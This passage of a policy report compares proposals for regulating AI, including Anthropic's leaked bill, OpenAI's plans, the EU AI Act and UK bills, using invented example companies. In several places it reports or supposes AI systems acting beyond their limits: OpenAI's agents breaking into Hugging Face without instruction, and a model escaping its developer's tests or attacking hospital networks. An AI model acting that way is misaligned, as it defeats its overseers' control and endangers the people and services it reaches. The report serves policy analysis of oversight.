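In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a much narrower blocking power than the June framework allowed for. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and the harm would have to reach the thresholds in California's SB 53 and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. These thresholds depend on the harm a model could cause, not on the size of its developer.

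The requirement that a danger be "imminent" could be hard to meet. If Giant could guide a novice through an attack on a power station, the danger would be serious from the day of its release, but the government might not be able to show that an attack was imminent until it had found an attacker. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk for its emergency orders, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce issue them without going to court first.

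Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. The June framework had warned about companies shopping for lenient evaluators, and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic admitted that the clause displacing state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

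*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) goes well beyond both of these documents. The plan would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations that they license would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, an internal use or even a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The plan applies to "frontier AI companies" but defines the tier less precisely than the June framework did.

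Two of the plan's principles concern speed. Developers could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The government would also slow the whole industry. In September, Amodei had considered either limiting the compute that companies use for research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). A developer at a threshold would in effect have to make a safety case. Parekh thinks the plan as a whole comes close to a licence to train, which seems right, except that training would stay legal until the government objected.

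OpenAI has also changed its position since June, though by less. In September it asked Congress to make evaluations of a model's alignment a mandatory gate before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). This implies that a model could be blocked, which the June blueprint had ruled out. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh points out that they gave government no role and named no means of enforcement.

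The invented developers from earlier sections show how differently the three designs with a definite scope, or at least a partial one, draw the frontier tier:

| Developer | ControlAI | OpenAI's June blueprint | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant's developer (2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion revenue) | Training licence | Almost certainly covered | Covered |
| Comet (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue) | Training licence | Depends on definitions that Congress would write | Probably not covered |
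| Student's developer (1.4 × 10^25 FLOP with artificial data, $4 million revenue) | Training licence if artificial data counts | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Helix's developer (1.8 × 10^22 FLOP) | Bans only | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Comet has trained one of the largest models in the world, but it falls below both of Anthropic's financial thresholds because the $2 billion it spent on AI over three years averages only about $670 million a year. Anthropic's lower compute threshold makes no difference to Student's developer either, because a company must also meet a financial threshold to be covered.

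### Can anyone do the judging?

All of these designs depend on someone being able to measure the danger. Khan lists the lack of ways to measure it as one of three core problems with OpenAI's plan, and the criticism applies to the other designs too. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, there are no agreed methods. Definitions also take time to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report critical cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents the requirement covers.

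The companies are still looking for a good measure on which to base limits. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after the first stage of training. They would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own figures and warning that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

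Qualified assessors are scarce too. Khan questions whether the United States needs a private market for them. Governments usually certify private assessors when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government staff could evaluate those directly. They would not be paid by the companies and would have access to classified information about weapons. The main cost would be salaries, because running tests takes far less compute than training a model. The Great American AI Act draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan concedes that the number of models and internal uses may grow, and that a mix of public and private assessors would then make sense. ARI similarly would hand the work to private firms only gradually, with the government approving each firm and able to step in when one fails.

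Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgements while the science remains poor, but still prefers to give that power to government because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

This is a fair reply, but it leaves open what a regulator should do when the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive. OpenAI's June plan would allow the model's release, while ControlAI would forbid it. A law that required a convincing safety case before good testing methods existed could amount to a ban on the most capable models. ControlAI might welcome that, but a legislator who wants safe models to reach the public should pay for research into testing before making approval depend on it.

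Khan also warns that if Congress displaced state laws before methods and assessors were ready, there would be a period in which neither the state nor the federal rules worked. Congress can displace state laws in a single vote, but methods and assessors take years to develop.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The most prominent person making this charge is David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". That dispute was about whether to treat Chinese open-weight models as stolen property, which Sacks said would cripple American developers who build on them. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports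 that in September he asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture too.

Others share the suspicion. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue continues to accelerate. Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, as he writes in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Scientific American noted that Anthropic made an earlier proposal for a pause days after it confidentially filed to go public.

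In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the accusation and says Anthropic has advocated regulation despite it. The more useful reply, to Sacks's question about permission, is that voluntary restraint isn't enough because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Anthropic has still taken some steps alone. It now waits 14 days before a new model may help with research on future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January, according to Stanton.

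The capture theory is a weak account of who would pay for audits and evaluations. Anthropic's own framework exempts nearly every start-up. A company that earns just over $500 million from AI could pay for a $5 million evaluation with 1% of its revenue. A waiting period for much stronger models would restrain the leader more than the companies behind it. Khan is right that the requirements would still impose a cost on a start-up about to enter the top tier, but government funding for its first evaluation would remove much of that cost.

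There are better reasons to worry about capture. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies it will measure, and whoever defines a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan would let companies contribute but leave the final text to the public body, which would publish its methods and have outsiders check them. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation. That may well be justified on security grounds, but distillation is how cheap competitors catch up. The leaked bill suggests that a company might use its influence to get lighter rules, under which it could choose and pay its evaluators, as well as heavy rules that only it can afford.

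### Is disclosure enough?

Sacks's critics think most of these proposals ask too little. Even Anthropic writes that transparency alone is insufficient for advanced AI. Khan gives the clearest reason. For most risks, a company that must publish a bad evaluation and may later be sued has a strong incentive to behave. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, neither publishing the evaluation nor suing the company undoes the harm. The case for a power to stop a model is therefore strongest for a few catastrophic risks and much weaker for everything else.

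The June directive shows what a blocking power looks like without rules. It is weak evidence against a statutory licence, which would have a published standard, equal treatment and a quick appeal to a court. But it suggests that the government will intervene in an emergency whether or not Congress passes a law, so if Congress doesn't create a formal blocking power, the government may improvise one.

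Some safety advocates doubt that even Amodei's November plan is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes that the plan would let states go further than federal law and wouldn't protect compliant companies from lawsuits, but still finds Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if the company always observed it. Both figures are median estimates from one group's model and are highly uncertain. Lifland would rather cap companies' compute for AI research, and would pause that research while the United States sought an agreement with China.

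None of these designs is law. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports little enthusiasm for the November plan outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

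## Which rules can reach every model, whatever its size?

Licences, audits and blocking powers apply mostly to frontier developers. The start-up that made Student would have few of these duties in America, and the spin-off that made Helix would have none. Legislators can cover developers like these with three kinds of baseline rule. Universal duties apply to everyone who supplies or uses AI professionally, use-triggered duties depend on what someone does with a system, and capability-triggered duties depend on what a model can do.

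Retouch, a fourth invented company, has four people and runs a photo-editing app. They downloaded an open-weight image model, fine-tuned it on holiday photographs and made it available through a website that earns €400,000 a year. No frontier law applies to Retouch.

### Duties for everyone

Few duties apply to every model, and those few are light. The EU's AI literacy duty comes close to universal. In the wording the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, anyone who provides an AI system or uses one professionally must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The measures should suit the staff's knowledge and the system's purpose, but nobody has to guarantee a particular level of understanding. The Retouch team could probably comply by spending an afternoon on the model's documentation and keeping a note of it.

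Working with an AI system is enough for this rule to apply, so a regulator doesn't have to detect any other trigger. But the regulator also has very little to enforce, and a careless company could comply without making anyone safer.

Heavier duties are hard to apply to every model because there are so many. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million, and spending one hour on each would occupy about 1,200 officials for a year. Any duty that requires an official to read something therefore has to apply to far fewer models. Even the EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models start at roughly 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

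### Duties that depend on use

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, sets transparency duties for AI systems of any size. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output, as far as technically feasible, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Generators already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, tell people when a system is reading their emotions, and label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties also apply to free open-source systems, most of which are exempt from the Act's other rules.

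Retouch has to mark a picture if it has added a person who wasn't there, but not if it has only brightened the sky, because Article 50 exempts ordinary editing. An inspector can check this in a few minutes by using Retouch to add a person to a picture and looking for the mark. If the team ignored the rule, the maximum fine would be €12,000, which is 3% of its turnover, because small firms face the lower of the Act's two limits for breaches of Article 50.

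The marks are easy to remove, though. Users of Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image model, could switch off its watermark by deleting one line of code. An unmarked picture may come from a camera or from someone who deleted that line, so Article 50 works much better on companies that operate openly than on people who intend to deceive.

The Act's heavier duties for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, so they would apply if the Retouch team turned its software into a tool for ranking job applicants. The July amendment makes these duties somewhat easier for small firms by letting them submit simplified technical documentation, which assessors must accept. When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation, describe known failures and give technical access. The provider can avoid this by clearly stating in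 advance that nobody should use the system for high-risk purposes.

Legislators can define a use quite precisely. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component", among other reasons. Under the amendment, AI that only does quality control in a machine is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The definition would normally exclude software that looks for cracked biscuits, but it would include software that stops a press when a worker's hand is inside.

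South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines a compute tier with duties triggered by use. If a system took at least 10^26 FLOP to train and meets further conditions about how advanced and risky it is, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The other main duties apply regardless of training compute. A company must tell customers in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label what the product generates. "High-impact" systems in listed fields, such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, also need a risk-management plan and human oversight. The company must decide whether its system is high-impact, but it can ask the science ministry to confirm.

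The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine that size would hurt Retouch, but Giant's developer earns as much in about two minutes. Student's hacking ability also triggers no duties under the Korean act, because Student falls below the compute line and finding flaws in software is not on the list of high-impact uses.

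### Bans on tools that make abusive images

The clearest capability-triggered rule so far took effect in the EU on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a supplier can break the ban in two ways. One is to supply a system intended for this purpose, such as a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. The other involves no bad intention, and a regulator has to establish that:

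- the system's design, training or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible;
- a user can get the output without significant technical modification;
- the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct the misuse that people report.

Retouch could easily fall into this second category. Its model learned human anatomy from millions of ordinary pictures, so it can probably undress somebody in a holiday photograph, though nobody built it to. The team would need to filter requests, check finished images and respond to complaints. This is substantial work for four people, but existing filters would handle much of it. The maximum fine for a small firm is 7% of turnover, or €28,000 for Retouch.

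Retouch can make its app legal by adding safeguards, whereas the developer of a systemic-risk model can't leave its tier by doing so. A small company can therefore keep a model with a dangerous ability as long as customers can't use that ability.

The British Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove the tool's purpose, so a general image model with poor filters falls outside the offence. But the offence covers a private individual who has such a tool in a single file on a laptop. The EU's ban would miss that person because it applies to suppliers and professional users. In December 2025, the government promised a similar offence for nudification tools. In *Artificial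 Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) lists these tools among the harms that AI already causes, because people use them "to humiliate and blackmail" others.

Even these rules are harder to check than they look. A regulator can test Retouch with a photograph of a consenting volunteer, but in most countries a tester who got it to produce child abuse images would be committing a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed giving itself the power to authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to run such tests. Consent is a different problem, because an app can't tell whether a customer has uploaded a self-portrait or a photograph of a colleague. A cautious company will therefore refuse both.

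The EU's ban covers AI systems, not bare models. Someone who publishes only the weights may be able to argue that they aren't yet a system, and that whoever adds an interface breaks the law. Nobody has tested this argument in court.

### A lower compute line for biology

Legislators can also set a lower compute threshold for specialised models, as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^26 for other models. Developers above either threshold had to report to the government on training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

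To apply the lower threshold, a developer needs to know only its compute and what share of its data is biological, and reporting costs little. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler gave, 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000, so the order applied to projects that a university laboratory could afford.

That threshold would still have missed Helix, which used less than a fifth of that compute, and AlphaFold, which used about a thousandth. A threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold would also cover training runs that cost about $70, nearly all of which are harmless.

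### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would classify models by the danger they pose. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

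The proposal borrows from two older systems. The Department of Energy categorises nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and what harm a release could do. Biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention help to set, run from 1 for harmless bacteria to 4 for viruses such as Ebola. The idea is attractive as a baseline rule because a small laboratory that works with Ebola needs the same containment as a large one. Giant and Student would be at the same level for cyberattacks, and Helix would be at a high level for biological weapons even though it cost very little to train.

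But experts haven't agreed on how to test models, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium and identify a virus. Six months is therefore a very short time to write a scale, and a model's level could rise overnight because somebody found a better prompt.

The proposal is also vague about small developers. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models, but the proposal doesn't assign anyone to classify other developers' models. Student's developer would presumably classify its own model and have an obvious reason to choose a low level. The rules for military and intelligence work are clearer because they depend on how a model is used. A contractor of any size would have to document risks, arrange independent testing before deployment and disclose serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk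 could be liable for the resulting harm.

### Cybersecurity duties along the supply chain

On 21 October, three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The paper calls on governments to place cybersecurity duties on four groups: frontier developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that offer models or AI applications to the public) and users. Each would have to secure the systems it controls.

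Only the developers' duty depends on being at the frontier. Student's start-up is too small to be a frontier developer, but it would have duties as an inference provider and a deployer because it hosts Student and sells access to it. Retouch would at least be a deployer. Companies wouldn't need to run a difficult test to find out whether these duties apply, because they know whether they host a model or sell an application. Regulating inference providers is particularly useful because many customers who want to run a large open-weight model rent the hardware from one.

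The blueprint's duty to secure one's own systems prevents theft and accidents, but stopping misuse also requires someone to watch what customers do. A start-up can protect its servers perfectly and still sell Student to a customer who uses it to attack a hospital. Someone who runs a stolen copy at home is a "user" with duties of their own, but is unlikely to follow them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules for inference providers, because many providers sell access to open-weight models that compete with OpenAI's.

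### Skills that serve attackers and defenders

Banning a capability seems most promising when it is narrow and easy to recognise. Four examples suggest that these two properties don't always come together, and that the cost to lawful users matters at least as much:

| Capability | Can a tester recognise the output? | Lawful work that a ban would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Making child abuse images | Yes, with legal permission to test | Almost none |
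| Making intimate images of a real adult | Yes, but not whether the person consented | A little |
| Redesigning toxins | Only with expert help, and perhaps laboratory work | Some research on medicines and antidotes |
| Finding flaws in software | Usually, by checking that the flaw is real | A large part of computer security |

Toxin design is narrow but hard to recognise, since a dangerous protein looks like any other string of letters to a layperson. Software flaws are fairly easy to recognise, but banning models from finding them would still be a bad idea, because defenders have to find the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. OpenAI has acknowledged this repeatedly, for example in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). In two pilot programmes that Narayan describes, British government teams used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across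 18 departments. A rule that kept this ability out of models would have left those vulnerabilities for others to find.

A test score doesn't solve the problem either. Finding security flaws depends heavily on reading code well, so a low threshold would cover most good programming models, while a high one would miss models that are still dangerous to a poorly defended school or clinic.

Developers have tried to separate attackers from defenders by checking who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders more capable models and puts stricter controls on the more powerful abilities, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Defenders who don't get such access are worse off. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, complains that increasingly restrictive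 models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while their adversaries face no such limits. Cisco sells security products, so this isn't a neutral view, but the complaint is plausible because a defender in the middle of a break-in can't wait two days for a company to approve an account.

Vetting also requires control over access, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up, and a two-person firm can't investigate thousands of customers. In a statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), OpenAI said that the industry could not rely on either vetted access or restricting knowledge alone. A rule triggered by a model's hacking ability therefore makes more sense if it imposes modest duties, such as keeping logs and reporting serious misuse, than if it imposes a ban.

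### Leaving the rest to use rules and criminal law

One reply is that the law can regulate what people do with models instead of classifying every model. Maldonado wants to keep frontier laws and use-based rules as separate layers that refer to each other where appropriate. The use-based layer would cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, areas where Colorado, Illinois and California already have rules. This approach is convincing for harms like discrimination in hiring, because the employer is easy to identify, the applicant can complain, and a court can order compensation, whatever the model's size.

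Criminal law can also deal with dual-use tools without anyone having to test what they can do. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the maker built the tool solely for crime and whether it has a substantial lawful market. The start-up that sells Student to 2,000 businesses for ordinary programming would probably be safe. Somebody who removed Student's refusals and advertised the result on a criminal forum would not be, and both outcomes seem right.

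But criminal law needs a culprit whom the police can find and whose intentions a court can judge. Many attackers work from countries that won't extradite them. There may have been no guilty intent in the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI says nobody had instructed its agents to target Hugging Face. A duty to secure and monitor one's systems applies without proof of intent, so there is good reason to have such a duty alongside the criminal law. Prosecution also comes too late if someone has already used a weapon that could kill thousands.

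Governments can also protect the likely targets. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and Narayan is considering adding ways to identify and report near misses that involve AI. Better defences make a hospital safer whichever model an attacker uses. In biology, governments can require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, since a person who designs a toxin with Helix still has to produce it. However, Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software, and some still did after a patch that caught most of them.

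## What has the United Kingdom debated, and why has it no frontier law?

No British law imposes duties specifically on companies that build the most capable AI models. Labour promised binding rules for these companies before it won the 2024 election, and Britain has a well-regarded public institute that tests their models. But ministers kept postponing the law, and on 6 December 2026 the business secretary argued against it. The government has instead tried to cover AI companies through a cybersecurity bill.

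### From five principles to an election promise

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a White Paper that ruled out a general AI law for the time being. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined this approach in *Governance of AI*. In this report's terms, the approach consisted entirely of baseline rules, most of them triggered by use. If a bank used Student, the invented small model with strong hacking skills, to decide who gets a loan, the financial regulator could investigate the bank, but nobody would regulate the start-up that trained Student.

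The regulators also had little money for the job. The government offered them a total of £10 million. In findings published by WiredGov, the committee said this looked inadequate even compared with the leading AI developers' revenues in Britain. By February 2024 the government accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding duties, but it didn't propose any.

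Labour went further in its manifesto that June, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This amounted to a frontier tier, although Labour did not specify how to identify these companies. The King's Speech in July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim without announcing a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the testing institute independence from ministers.

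The politics changed in January 2025. The British government adopted an AI action plan that was mostly about economic growth, and President Trump took office in the United States and began to undo his predecessor's AI rules. A month later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Ministers then spoke of a broader bill that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work, which tied the frontier rules to a bitter dispute with musicians, writers and film-makers.

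Peers were still complaining about the delay in June 2026. In a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one of them said, "The US fears falling behind China; the UK fears impeding growth." The same speaker pointed out that the government was willing to legislate across sectors on cybersecurity but not on AI safety. Four months later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that still couldn't agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

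### What the AI Security Institute cannot compel

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, who test advanced models for dangerous abilities and try to get past their safeguards. No Act of Parliament gives it power over the companies whose models it tests.

The institute's access to models began with a promise that developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By the following May, it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Greg Clark, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wanted the government to name the developers that had refused. Bad publicity was about the only penalty available. The institute was also careful not to sound like a regulator. According to *Will the UK's unique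 AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the institute said it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

Access has improved since then. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access", whereas a British factory inspector doesn't need a foreign government's help to enter a factory.

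Suppose the developer of Giant, the invented frontier model, gives the institute two weeks to test it before release, and the testers find that it can break into hospital networks. They can tell the developer and warn ministers, but they can't delay the release, order better safeguards or insist on testing the next version. If Giant later escapes from one of the developer's own tests, the developer doesn't have to tell the institute.

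The Hugging Face attack made this last weakness hard to ignore. In September Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, the new AI minister, to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

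Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister's message to the developers of the most powerful systems was "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). British law does not require them to comply.

There is a case for keeping the institute out of enforcement, since companies may show more to scientists who can't fine them. Their cooperation does produce useful warnings. For example, the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). But the UK could still have a law if another body enforced it.

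### Frontier bills and bills for everyone

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, proposes a narrow bill on frontier safety in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. AISI would become independent of ministers, but its work would stay technical: improving evaluations, promoting international standards and supporting outside assessors. Making it a regulator would, according to the paper, threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. ControlAI's licensing scheme, by contrast, would give AISI the power to issue licences.

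The bill would leave details such as thresholds, model access and reporting formats to be decided later. This makes sense because compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and a minister can usually change a regulation in months while a new Act may take years. But Parliament would be voting for a frontier tier without knowing which developers it would cover, and a government that disliked the law could later set the threshold too high to cover any of them.

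The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, has no frontier tier. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to designate an AI officer and let accredited outsiders audit it. Anyone who trains a model would have to give the authority a record of the third-party data used, and suppliers would have to label products that involve AI.

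Retouch, the invented four-person photo app, would therefore have to make one of the four its AI officer and prepare for an audit. Under the bill, burdens should be proportionate to benefits, so the authority might be lenient with such a firm. But nearly every office in Britain now uses some AI, and an authority responsible for all of them would have little time left for Giant. The bill is much better suited to addressing unfair or careless uses of AI than catastrophic risks, and it has not become law.

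In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similarly broad view. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described problems at every stage from the design of a system to the remedies for people it harms. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. That chain includes the developer, so the body could oversee Giant as well as the employer that uses it. A body limited to discrimination and privacy, however, would have no obvious reason to check whether Giant can attack a power station.

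The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that month. As its title indicates, it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, so it is at the extreme frontier end of the British proposals. The trigger for such a law is difficult to write, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. The trigger has to be an earlier development, such as AI that automates AI research, and there is no agreed test for that either. Bills from backbench MPs also rarely pass unless the government finds time for them.

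The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, wants ministers to have emergency powers over AI. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some peers have asked for something similar, an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. These powers don't need a frontier tier, because an emergency would trigger them. If a copy of Student were spreading through hospital networks, it wouldn't matter how little compute Student took to train.

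Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, already lets ministers make regulations when an event threatens serious harm. But those regulations lapse after 30 days, and the Act was not written with AI in mind. A dedicated power could specify in advance which data centres must obey an order and whom officials should call. That preparation matters because, as the Cabinet Office warns, an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

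However, a kill switch only works on data centres in Britain, and ministers can't order one in Texas to shut down. Switching off a model hurts any British companies that depend on it too, which is why critics told Kelly's publication that Britain must also rely less on foreign technology.

The proposals would treat the invented companies very differently:

| Proposal | Trigger | Giant's developer | Student's developer | Retouch |
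|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute's frontier bill | A technical threshold, set later | Almost certainly covered | Depends on the threshold | Not covered |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Developing, deploying or using AI in business | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Human rights committee's oversight body | A place in the AI supply chain | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence | Depends on the definition | Probably not covered | Not covered |
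| Centre for Long-Term Resilience's powers | An emergency | Only in an emergency | Only in an emergency | Only in an emergency |

The broad proposals cover Student's developer, but they would mostly give it the same duties as Retouch, which has no dangerous model. The frontier bill has the right duties for Student's developer but may not cover it.

### The October amendment to the cyber bill

The government chose none of these. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill updates rules from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, to protect their computer systems. It also extends those rules to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. An operator would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of discovering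 a significant incident and send a full report within 72.

The bill also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or has built something on an open-weight one, regulators could designate the model's developer as a critical supplier, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its own models and penalise it for refusing, whichever country it was in.

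The government describes the amendment more modestly, as a way to help officials learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation are to follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, made the reasonable complaint that Parliament would probably get only one real chance, on 26 October, to scrutinise such broad powers. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because ministers may intend to use broad powers narrowly. Companies won't know what they have to do until the secondary legislation exists.

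The amendment starts from incidents and essential services rather than model size for several reasons. The simplest is that an amendment has to be relevant to its bill, and this bill is about the security of essential services. Amending it was also the quickest route, since it was already near the end of its passage and a new frontier bill would have had to start from the beginning. British regulators already know the operators of these services, who have to answer their questions. A compute threshold would also cover mostly American and Chinese companies, whereas a failure in a British service, such as a broken water pump in Leeds, is clearly within Parliament's remit.

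The duty therefore depends on how a model is used, and it can extend to the developer. If a water company relied on Student to control its pumps, the start-up could become a critical supplier despite its size. Giant's developer would have no duties if no essential service depended on Giant, but that is unlikely for a leading general-purpose model.

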